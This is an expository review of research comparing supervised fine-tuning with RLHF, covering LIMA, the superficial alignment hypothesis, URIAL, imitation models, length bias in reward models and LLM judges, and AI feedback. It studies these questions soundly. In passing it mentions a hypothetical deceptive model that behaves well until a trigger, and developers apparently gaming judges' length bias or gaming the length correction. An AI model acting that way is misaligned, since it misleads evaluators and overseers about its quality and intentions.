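Zhou and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the same pairs and instructions. It preferred LIMA to DaVinci003 by 54% to 23%, or 70% without ties, a lead far too large to be chance. GPT-4 and the crowd workers agreed that LIMA was ahead but not on whether its lead was small or large. GPT-4 preferred LIMA to Claude in only 14% of cases, against 24% for the crowd workers, so it was not more favorable to LIMA in general.

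A developer who wants to know whether a cheap SFT model can replace DaVinci003 may reasonably count ties as successes, but ties are not evidence that either model is better.

### Why the result says little about the method

DaVinci003 belongs to OpenAI's GPT-3 family. According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI trained it with PPO and a reward model, as it had InstructGPT. LIMA and DaVinci003 had different developers, base models and pretraining data, as well as different fine-tuning methods and data. Any of these differences could explain a nine-point lead or have hidden a larger one.

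The other rows of the table show why the result is a poor comparison of training methods. GPT-4 had RLHF, and Claude had reinforcement learning from AI feedback. If LIMA's narrow lead over DaVinci003 were evidence for SFT, its heavy losses to these two would be stronger evidence for preference training. Neither inference is sound, because GPT-4 and Claude differed from LIMA in much more than their fine-tuning method. Zhou and colleagues note that some of the opponents were highly tuned products whose developers may have had millions of real user prompts.

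Only Alpaca 65B shared LIMA's base model. The researchers made it themselves by fine-tuning the same LLaMA on 52,000 examples from an existing dataset, and LIMA clearly beat it. This is good evidence that the choice of SFT examples can matter more than their number, but both models were trained with SFT alone. To learn what RLHF adds, the researchers would have had to apply preference training to LIMA, or to another copy of the same LLaMA, and compare the result with the original LIMA.

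Comparing DaVinci003 with its predecessor, DaVinci002, would have kept the developer constant, but it still would not have been a clean test. Scale AI says DaVinci002 was trained by SFT on written demonstrations and on model outputs that had scored highly, so human ratings had shaped its training too.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues were more interested in how much SFT or RLHF adds to a base model than in which works better. Their superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, whether by SFT or RLHF, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a base model can already write helpful replies, and later training makes them more likely than other continuations.

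If the hypothesis is right, SFT and RLHF should differ little on tests with known answers, but they could still differ a lot on preference tests, where raters see the format.

The researchers derive a more testable corollary, that a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a base model. Some of their smaller experiments fit it well. LIMA was trained without any conversations, and in 6 of 10 trial chats it failed to follow a request within three turns. After the researchers retrained it with 30 added dialogues, the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. A model with no prior ability to converse seems unlikely to learn how from 30 dialogues.

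They also trained 7-billion-parameter models on between 2,000 and 32,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers and found no improvement from the extra data. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the scores depended partly on format. ChatGPT scored the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6, and its instructions described the top score as an answer made easy to read with headings, bullet points or numbered lists. Such a score will stop rising once the model has learned the format, even if its answers could still improve in other ways.

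The forum essay *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false* objects that the LIMA results include no benchmark tests and that "sufficiently" is undefined. It also argues that a small set of good answers cannot make a model reliably safe, because a deceptive character who behaves well until some trigger would give the same answers. One reply is that the hypothesis was never a claim that bad answers would be eliminated. LIMA was trained on 13 safety examples and responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, which may be sufficient for some uses but not others. It responded safely to only 6 of the 10 of those prompts that had malicious intent. When a user planned to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and gave guidelines for using it.

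The corollary may also be true while the hypothesis is false, because a model might learn something new from a few examples. More direct evidence would have to show what training changes inside an answer.

### Assistant behaviour from a prompt alone

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for such evidence token by token. They had a chat model answer a question, always taking its most probable next token. At each position they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the chat model's next token. For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, that token was also the base model's most probable at 77.7% of positions, and among its top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens mostly concerned style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot". Differences were largest at the start of an answer and shrank as it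 went on.

In one RLHF model and two SFT models, 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three. By this measure, the two methods changed the base model by about the same amount.

The measure can make a large change look small, though, because the base model always continues text that the chat model has written and never has to produce an answer on its own. If 7.8% of the tokens in a 200-token answer fall outside the top three, that is about 16 tokens, and one of them can change the rest of the answer. If the chat model writes "cannot" where the base model would have started giving instructions, the user gets a refusal, and the base model will then continue the refusal naturally.

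Lin and colleagues next tried to get assistant behaviour with no training at all. Their method, URIAL, puts a description of a helpful assistant and three example answers in front of every question, about 1,000 tokens in total. The examples greet the user, give detail (usually in a numbered list) and finish with a friendly summary. GPT-4 scored answers to 800 ordinary prompts from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement, while ChatGPT scored safety on 200 harmful ones. The averages over all six were:

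| Base model | Simple prompt | URIAL | SFT version | RLHF version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.46 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | – | 4.67 |

The first row has an SFT model and an RLHF model with the same base, which LIMA lacked. Their averages are almost equal, but the SFT model, Vicuna, scored higher on helpfulness (4.43 against 4.10), and the RLHF model, Meta's own chat version, scored higher on safety (5.00 against 4.60). The comparison is still not matched, because the two models had different developers and data. Vicuna's developers had also trained it to imitate ChatGPT, so some effects of OpenAI's RLHF may have reached it through the examples.

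When people compared answers to 100 of the prompts, they preferred URIAL in 16.5% of cases, preferred the RLHF version of Llama 2 70B in 8.4%, and called the other 75.1% ties. If ties are counted as in LIMA's headline, URIAL was equal or preferred in 91.6% of cases and the RLHF model in 83.5%. So few comparisons had a winner that URIAL's lead could be chance. But the ties suggest that a good prompt closed most of the visible gap between a base model and a chat model, at least for single questions of this kind.

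*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested URIAL on more base models and found less favourable results. It compared them with their official chat versions on MT-Bench, which uses two-turn conversations scored by an automatic judge. On the first turn, URIAL matched the chat version only for Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. On the second turn, URIAL did significantly worse, perhaps because its prompt contains no example of a follow-up question. Lin and colleagues had warned that models may still need training for coding, mathematics and use as interactive agents.

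### When raters like an imitation

In 2023 many developers were making cheap chat models by fine-tuning open base models on ChatGPT's answers, and early results suggested that these copies were nearly as good as ChatGPT. To check this, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained their own copies using SFT on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations from the web. Crowd workers compared the copies with ChatGPT on 255 new prompts and rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

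Tests with known answers gave a very different picture. The copies did no better than their base models on any benchmark the researchers tried, including general knowledge and programming, and on some they did worse. These are the results for Natural Questions, which asks for short facts:

| Model | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 20 |
| SFT on broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
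| SFT on 6,000 ChatGPT answers to similar questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Some of the drop after broad training may come from the form of the answers, as with InstructGPT's reading scores, because the copies had learned to chat. Gudibande and colleagues suspect such a conflict. Some of the gain from the 6,000 targeted examples may likewise come from learning to answer briefly. Even so, the broad copies had not acquired ChatGPT's knowledge.

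The copies had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained copy did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT used a list 83% of the time. GPT-4 classed 98% of that copy's answers as authoritative in tone, compared with 57% of the base model's. Asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, a copy gave an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, just as ChatGPT did, but the content was entirely wrong. Crowd workers without special knowledge could easily miss this. The researchers had removed coding prompts from the human comparison because crowd workers could not judge them reliably. GPT-4's judgments showed the same trends as the crowd workers'.

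A preference test can therefore overrate SFT models as well as RLHF models. These copies were trained without a reward model, but they learned a style that people like from the answers of a model already trained with RLHF. This also makes LIMA's win rates harder to interpret. Its researchers chose and wrote training answers for their consistent assistant style, and they published no benchmark scores that could show what else had changed. They graded 50 of LIMA's answers and rated half excellent and 12% failures, but the sample is small and they were judging their own model.

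Larger base models improved both the ratings and the benchmark scores, but more imitation data improved neither. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model's abilities come mainly from pretraining and that fine-tuning helps bring out knowledge already in the model, which is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis. They tested only SFT on ChatGPT's outputs and noted that using ChatGPT to supply preferences might have worked better.

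### Later tests of the hypothesis

The success of the 6,000 targeted examples cast doubt on the strong version of the hypothesis, and later experiments added to that doubt. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that style and formatting stopped improving after about 100 examples, while reasoning on maths and multi-step questions continued to improve with more. Performance grew roughly in proportion to *D*^(1/*b*), where *D* is the number of examples. If *b* were 10, each doubling of the data would raise performance by about 7%. Scores in the SOS-Bench study also rose with more SFT data. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports that changing only the last layer of the base model reproduced most of the chat model's safety behaviour, but not its results on school maths or TruthfulQA.

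The best recent test starts from the complaint that nobody had defined "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure how much information one must add to a model to get good performance. For a task *T*, a target score δ and a model with parameters θ, they define

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

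This is the length of the shortest program *P* that reaches the score when it can use the model. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one when a pretrained model is available. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or a small set of extra parameters, so the same measure applies to both URIAL and LIMA.

Examples take up less space than their length suggests, because the program stores them in compressed form and uses the model to decompress them. A token to which the model gives a probability of 0.5 takes one bit to store. If LIMA's 750,000 tokens averaged two bits each, the whole dataset would take up less than 200 kilobytes.

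Very short programs produced large gains. The three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, but a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. Similar programs greatly improved translation into French. The highest scores required much longer programs. The base version of the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model, to reach its best GSM8K score, 58.4%. After its developers' full post-training, it could reach 82.8%. Post-training also greatly shortened the program needed for good performance. The base version of Olmo 3 7B needed about 600 kilobytes for its best maths score, while the post-trained version gained little from programs longer than about one kilobyte. Both models' post-training had included training data for GSM8K, which may explain some of this.

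The measure can support the hypothesis but never refute it, because nobody can compute the length of the shortest program and the researchers can only report the shortest they found. Finding a short program proves that little added information is enough, but one may exist even if they fail to find it. They also decline to say how short is short enough. The length of a finished program leaves out the data and computation used to find it, which are much of what developers pay for. The study also treats post-training as one block, so it does not separate the effects of SFT from those of RLHF. Repeating the measurement after each stage of Olmo 3's post-training would show which stage reduced the added information needed for good performance.

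Measured this way, a base model already seems to hold most of the information needed for many ordinary tasks, as the modest version of the hypothesis claims. The stronger version, that later training teaches only format, does not fit the gains in reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), a minimal amount of SFT taught a small Olmo model the form of an answer, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems then improved its reasoning. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports interventions on models' internal states before and after post-training. The hypothesis held for how the models represented a text, but in some of them, including the reasoning version of Olmo 3, less information was available at the point where the model gives its answer.

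Defenders can reply that the base model could already reason better but rarely did. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes this position and claims that no amount of post-training can bring out a capability that pretraining never supplied. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the useful question is whether training makes existing behaviour more likely or adds new behaviour, and that SFT and reinforcement learning can each do both. Good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning with a strong KL penalty may only amplify existing behaviour.

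The exact solution behind DPO shows how hard it can be to tell whether training has amplified an existing behaviour or added a new one. The solution only reweights the SFT model's answers by their reward, so an answer with probability zero stays at zero. But suppose the SFT model gives a correct answer once in a million attempts, that answer earns one point more reward than all the others, and β is 0.1. The trained model will then give it about 2% of the time. This is only amplification, but anyone who had tested the SFT model on a few thousand attempts would probably have concluded that it could not do the task.

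## Rewarding length alone: how much of an RLHF win is longer answers

RLHF usually makes a model's answers longer, and judges tend to pick the longer of two answers. Some of that preference is reasonable, because a longer answer can contain more. The part that the added content doesn't justify is length bias, and a win rate that includes it overstates how much RLHF improved the answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) tested how large this effect could be by running RLHF with a reward that depended only on length. The resulting models beat their SFT versions about as often as models trained with the usual reward did.

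### Where the extra reward came from

Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on three public preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, where users' upvotes decide which of two answers counts as better. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both answers, with prompts designed to make one worse. For each dataset, the researchers took an existing SFT model, trained a reward model on the preferences and ran PPO.

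| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average answer after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Rise in average reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Share of the rise not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

For the last row, the researchers grouped answers by length, in bins 20 tokens wide, and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each bin. Suppose the SFT model's 100-token answers average a reward of 0 and its 200-token answers average 1. If PPO makes every answer 200 tokens long and these also average 1, the overall average rises, but the gain within bins is zero because the new answers score no higher than the SFT model's own 200-token answers.

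This method needs answers from both models in the same group, and WebGPT and Stack had few such groups. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated PPO with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept more of the answers comparable in length. The shares became 15.1%, 56.5% and 19.1%, so the 2.0% for WebGPT is imprecise, though length still accounts for most of the gain there. Stack's share was probably higher because its SFT model's answers were already close to the 256-token limit and could not get much longer.

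### PPO with a length reward

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

An answer of the target length *L* gets a reward of 1, and an answer half that length gets 0.5. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The reward does not depend on an answer's content or on the human or synthetic preferences. The KL penalty stayed in place.

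They also drew eight answers from the SFT model for each prompt and kept the longest, as a baseline that needs no further training. Simulated labellers, built from twelve differently prompted OpenAI models, compared all of these with ordinary SFT answers on 500 prompts per task. The table gives the win rates over SFT, with average lengths in tokens in brackets.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
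| PPO with the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |
| Length reward without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |

With 500 prompts, the 95% interval is about four points either way, so the first two rows are indistinguishable. So on these tasks, beating SFT is not evidence that a model has learned anything from the preferences about what makes an answer good. The two kinds of PPO model may still differ in quality, because the table compares each only with SFT, and they could have won on different prompts for different reasons.

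The third row is evidence against the explanation that the judges just like long answers. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest-of-eight answers were about 20% longer than those from length-only PPO but did little or no better than ordinary SFT answers. On Stack, longest-of-eight and length-only PPO had almost the same length and win rate. Length-only PPO on WebGPT also won nearly as often as normal PPO, though its answers were half as long. So training on length must have improved the answers in some way besides making them longer.

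Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty was responsible. The easiest way to lengthen an answer is to repeat things, but the penalty for that is high because the SFT model would rarely do it. The model may have learned to reach the target by adding description instead. This fits the last row, where removing the penalty gave longer answers and lower win rates on WebGPT and RLCD. Alternatively, reinforcement learning may make a model's choice of tokens less random whatever the reward, which would mean fewer stray errors in sampled answers. Picking the longest of eight samples may also favor answers that ramble. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

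### How a mild preference becomes a strong one

The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly. The preferred answer was the longer one in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. But when the reward models scored eight answers to the same prompt, the correlations between score and length were 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively.

The likely reason is that the reward models learned to reward little besides length. On most training pairs, they never scored one answer much higher than the other. When they did, the higher score mostly went to the longer answer, even when it was the wrong choice. The WebGPT reward model predicted labellers' choices only 61.5% of the time, not far above the 55.7% achieved by always picking the longer answer.

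Singhal and colleagues tried to remove the length bias by discarding pairs until longer answers were preferred no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to guessing. The correlation between reward and length hardly changed on RLCD, but it disappeared on Stack, where the reward model still chose correctly 61.9% of the time. PPO with the Stack reward model produced answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's 203, and the simulated labellers preferred them to normal PPO's answers 57% of the time. Preference training can therefore win comparisons with shorter answers if the data contain something besides length to learn.

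DPO also lengthened answers on all three tasks, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, so the problem isn't specific to PPO. A reward model for harmlessness tended to favor shorter answers, with a correlation of about −0.3 between length and reward, presumably because a brief refusal is usually harmless. PPO with that reward did not make answers longer.

### Estimating a human win rate at equal length

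The judges in those experiments were language models. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2024) used human judges, and estimated how often those judges would have preferred RLHF if its answers had been no longer than SFT's. The paper mainly compares human with AI feedback, but it also compares models trained on each with an SFT model. People preferred the RLHF model's summaries of Reddit posts to the SFT model's 73% of the time. The RLHF summaries averaged 161 characters and the SFT summaries 132.

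To adjust for this, they first recorded two things about each comparison: the length of the RLHF summary divided by that of the SFT summary, and which one the rater preferred. They then fitted a logistic regression, which finds the *a* and *b* that best predict the raters' choices:

$$P(\text{RLHF preferred}) = \sigma\!\left(a + b\,\frac{\mathrm{len}_{\mathrm{RLHF}}}{\mathrm{len}_{\mathrm{SFT}}}\right)$$

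Finally, they set the ratio to 1 and calculate the predicted win rate. With illustrative values of *a* = −2.05 and *b* = 2.5, the formula gives 73% at the average ratio of about 1.22 and 61% at a ratio of 1, which is the adjusted figure that Lee and colleagues report.

Adjusting for answer length removed about half of RLHF's margin above a 50% win rate in summarisation. In helpful dialogue it removed only about a fifth, reducing the win rate from 64% to 61%. For harmlessness, raters judged each answer by itself and called 76% of RLHF's answers harmless, against 64% of the SFT model's. The adjustment raised RLHF's figure slightly, to an estimated 78% at the SFT model's average length.

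RLHF therefore still beats SFT on all three tasks after the adjustment, but the tasks were not chosen at random. Lee and colleagues also tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, and found that neither human nor AI feedback meaningfully improved on SFT after they adjusted for length. The adjusted figures are also uncertain. In a separate summarisation experiment, RLHF's win rate over SFT fell from 74% to 67%. The researchers call the method imperfect because it assumes the regression captured how length affects preference. They would rather have trained the models to write answers of similar length.

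### Correcting an automatic judge

Length can also decide comparisons between models that have had no RLHF. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on a dozen SFT datasets and some mixtures of them, then used GPT-4 to compare the results with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model that LIMA was also compared with. The models' win rates correlated at 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in their answers. The model trained on ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared chatbot conversations, won 70.5% of the time. The one trained on FLAN V2, whose example answers are less than a tenth as long, won 3.2%, although it scored slightly higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

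Wang and colleagues do not think GPT-4 scored answers on length alone, and with so few models the correlation cannot show what drove the scores. The ShareGPT answers came largely from stronger models and probably differed from FLAN's in much more than length. But an SFT model trained on short answers is clearly at a disadvantage in a preference test. InstructGPT's SFT examples were also short, which may explain some of RLHF's lead in that study.

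A simpler test is to change only the instructions a model gets. AlpacaEval compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, which by definition scores 50% against itself. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo's score rose to 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when it was told to be as concise as it could while keeping the necessary information.

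Their correction has the same logic as that of Lee and colleagues, with two more terms. For a model *m*, a baseline *b* and a prompt *x*, they predict the judge's preference as

$$P(m \text{ preferred} \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here θ is a model's general strength, γ_x is the difficulty of the prompt, and ψ is how much difficulty matters to a given model. The lengths of the two answers are ℓ_m and ℓ_b, and *s* is the standard deviation of the difference between them across prompts. Because tanh levels off, the first extra paragraph counts for more than the fifth. The corrected win rate is calculated by fitting the formula to the judge's verdicts, setting the length difference to zero, and averaging the predictions over all 805 prompts. Suppose φ is 1 and two models differ only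 in the length of their answers. The model whose answers are longer by one standard deviation wins 68% of the time, and at two standard deviations it wins 72%. The corrected win rate is 50% in both cases.

With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's score varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% as the instructions changed. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98 on 38 models, although an improvement of that size could still be chance (*p* = 0.07). These are some of the changes to the leaderboard of March 2024:

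| Model | Average length | Raw score | Corrected score | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | up 20 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | up 5 |
| Snorkel's DPO version of Mistral, best of 16 answers | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | down 8 |

Dubois and colleagues found that the largest falls in rank were among open models with preference training, and suggest that their developers had exploited the judge's bias toward long answers. But GPT-4, also trained with RLHF, rose 20 places, so preference training does not have to produce answers that win by being long. Length also can't be the whole reason that Qwen 2.5 beat models that were much better at mathematics on AlpacaEval 2, since those scores are already corrected for length.

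The correction can be gamed. A developer could cut a model's worst answers down to a few characters. The regression would then attribute their losses to their length and predict that the model would do well at full length. Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers and raised a score from 3.7% to 25.9%. They then added a penalty that makes the regression attribute results to the model's strength before attributing them to length. This reduced the gamed score to 12.2% and barely affected scores that had not been gamed.

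### When a correction removes a real gain

Suppose RLHF teaches a model to add a useful warning to half of its answers. Those answers are longer than the SFT model's and win 80% of the time. The other half are the same length as before and win 50%, so the raw win rate is 65%. A regression on length will estimate a 50% win rate at equal length, which removes the entire improvement. Lengths and verdicts alone can't distinguish this case from one where the added text is padding that raters happen to like.

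*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) shows how a correlation between length and score can be mistaken for length bias. Six judge models scored answers against lists of criteria, and among answers to the same question, longer ones scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.74. But one family of models wrote answers 2.3 times as long as another's, and the two families' average scores were almost equal. Within a question, answers that met more of the criteria also tended to be longer, so the correlation reflected completeness, and an adjustment based on it would have penalised complete answers.

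Win rates without such criteria may partly work the same way. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits the win rate into a part that does not depend on length, such as correctness, and a part that depends on how much information an answer contains. It attributes the effect of length to the second part. It proposes comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length, which avoids the regression but still gives a model no credit for including more information.

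By contrast, *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models used more words than necessary even when told to be concise, and their wordier answers were often less accurate. How much of the extra length is useful therefore depends on the model and the task. An equal-length comparison is easiest to defend for summaries, because they are meant to be brief. For open questions, it is safer to report both the raw and the length-corrected win rates. The raw rate is closer to what raters wanted, and the corrected rate shows how much of the result could be due to length.

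### Length bias in current judges

Tests with padded answers come closest to isolating the bias. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five models 50 pairs of answers to judge. In each pair, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. The score below is the share of pairs on which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share on which it chose the shorter.

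| Judge | Preference for the padded answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

The two negative scores are small enough to be chance with 50 pairs. When the shorter answer was a truncated one, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so none of them simply disliked length. (Most had a still stronger taste for formatted text.)

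Whether an automatic judge can replace people depends on whether it favours length more than they do. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, the average judge's preference for longer answers was 4.7 points stronger than people's. GPT-4o-mini had the largest gap, at 11.3 points, while two small models favoured length slightly less than people did. When people rated two answers equal but the judge preferred one, it picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

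In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) controlled length as Lee and colleagues had recommended, by making the models write to a fixed budget. They had four models summarise 200 science articles from *The Guardian*. At first, four judge models preferred the longer summary in 74% of the pairs where they picked a winner. Each model then revised its summary to about a tenth of the article's length. The longer summary still won 57% of the time, although winners were now only about one word longer on average. A one-word difference is unlikely to affect a judge's choice, so the remaining advantage probably comes from something associated with length, such as an extra detail.

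By contrast, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on MT-Bench and found almost no correlation between their verdicts and the difference in length, at most about 0.01. This is surprisingly low, because chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02 in 2,391 comparisons, and even an unbiased judge should favour length a little if better answers tend to be fuller. The correlation was 0.001 for Llama 3.3 70B, which strongly preferred padding in Soumik's test. Norman and colleagues limit the finding to the single set of judging instructions they used, and it seems too weak to show that the bias has gone.

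The reward models used in training have changed more clearly. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes a test in which reward models chose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school maths problem. An older model chose correctly 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was wordy and 49.5% when it was concise. For a newer 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork, the figures were 71.0% and 84.9%. Developers seem to have reduced the old bias towards wordy answers so much that it has reversed on maths problems.

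RLHF can still make answers much longer. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) found that training Qwen3-8B with a standard reinforcement learning method doubled the average length of its answers, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts with an automatic judge. Newer versions of Arena-Hard include a correction for length. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) used the corrected test to compare a model whose reward ignored length with one whose reward discouraged unnecessary length. The first model wrote much longer answers but had no lead after the correction.

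The strongest recent evidence that preference training can do more than lengthen answers comes from the same Qwen3-8B experiments. With a reward that took length into account, the model's Arena-Hard score rose from 77.2 to 92.8 while its average answer grew by only seven tokens. Length therefore can't explain the gain, though the judge may have favored other features of style.

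## Same prompts, same strong model: example answers against AI feedback

Correcting a win rate for length makes it fairer but doesn't show whether better example answers would have helped as much as preference training. A strong language model can write answers for a weaker one to imitate, or it can provide AI feedback by judging the weaker model's answers. In early 2024, it was common to combine SFT on answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with feedback from the stronger GPT-4. In a study first published that February, Sharma and colleagues tested what feedback would add if GPT-4 also wrote the examples, and found that it added almost nothing when GPT-4 was the judge.

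### How the two methods shared the prompts

Sharma and colleagues use "teacher" for the model that writes the SFT answers and "critic" for the model that judges pairs of answers. They took about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, which already had answers from GPT-3.5, and collected new answers from GPT-4 and the first version of Claude. They trained base models from several families, including Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek.

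The SFT-only students trained on answers to all the prompts. The feedback students had SFT on only 10% of them, because more SFT had barely improved Llama 7B. For each of the other prompts, the critic compared an answer from the teacher with one from the student, and DPO trained the student on the critic's preferences. Researchers more often compare two answers from the student, but this team got better models by comparing the teacher's answer with the student's, and wanted to test AI feedback at its strongest.

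AlpacaEval then compared each student's answers to 805 instructions with those of DaVinci003, without any correction for length. These were the results with GPT-4 as critic and judge:

| SFT answers from | Feedback from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, all prompts | none | the baseline |
| GPT-3.5, 10% of prompts | GPT-4, 90% of prompts | more than 10 points above the baseline for most students |
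| GPT-4, all prompts | none | as good as GPT-3.5 answers plus feedback, or better, for every student |
| GPT-4, 10% of prompts | GPT-4, 90% of prompts | little or no better than GPT-4 answers alone |

The results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues conclude that AI feedback helps mainly when the critic is better than the teacher. If they are right, much of the apparent benefit of feedback came from using GPT-4 as the critic when a weaker model had written the examples.

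Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a difference of less than about five points between two students could be chance. The gains of more than 10 points are unlikely to be chance, but a student described as "as good as" another could be modestly better or worse. The researchers also tuned SFT more carefully, trying three learning rates for it and only one for DPO, with a single value of β for all students.

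Both methods used the same prompts and the same strong model, but GPT-4's written answers contained far more information than its verdicts. A verdict is a choice between two answers, so it carries at most one bit, and the verdicts on about 41,000 pairs contained at most about five kilobytes. If the 46,000 written answers averaged 200 tokens, with one bit of information per token, they contained more than a megabyte. This makes it less surprising that SFT kept up, though most of the information in an answer concerns its exact wording and may be of little use to the student.

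### Why imitation might be enough

To explain the result, Sharma and colleagues use a bandit problem, a simple model of choosing an action and receiving a reward. It has 100 possible answers, ranked from worst to best. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th place and the student's around the 40th. SFT trains the student on 500,000 of the teacher's answers, so it ends up near the 80th place. For feedback, a perfect critic judges 500,000 pairs of the student's own answers, and a reward model learns from these judgments. The exact solution behind DPO, with its factor exp(r/β), then gives the trained student's probabilities. With β at 0.1, the student improves but stays well below the teacher. Its starting point limits the improvement because feedback can only reinforce answers the student already gives.

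As an invented example, suppose the student's answers follow a bell curve around the 40th place with a standard deviation of 10 places, and each place adds 0.02 to the reward. With β at 0.1, the formula moves the average up by 10² × 0.02 / 0.1, or 20 places, to the 60th. Halving β would move it to the 80th place, level with the teacher. But of the million answers in the 500,000 pairs, only about 30 would have ranked 80th or higher. The reward model would have to score answers better than almost all those it had seen, and a student that maximised those scores might only exploit the reward model's mistakes.

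By the same argument, AI feedback could work better than example answers if the student sometimes wrote better answers than the teacher usually does. DPO could then train the student to favor those answers, while SFT would train it to copy the teacher's bad answers along with its good ones.

The bandit only partly matches the experiment, because every real pair included an answer from the teacher. When GPT-3.5 was the teacher, few answers in the pairs were as good as GPT-4's, so the argument holds. But when GPT-4 was the teacher, every pair contained a GPT-4 answer, so a lack of good answers can't explain why feedback added so little.

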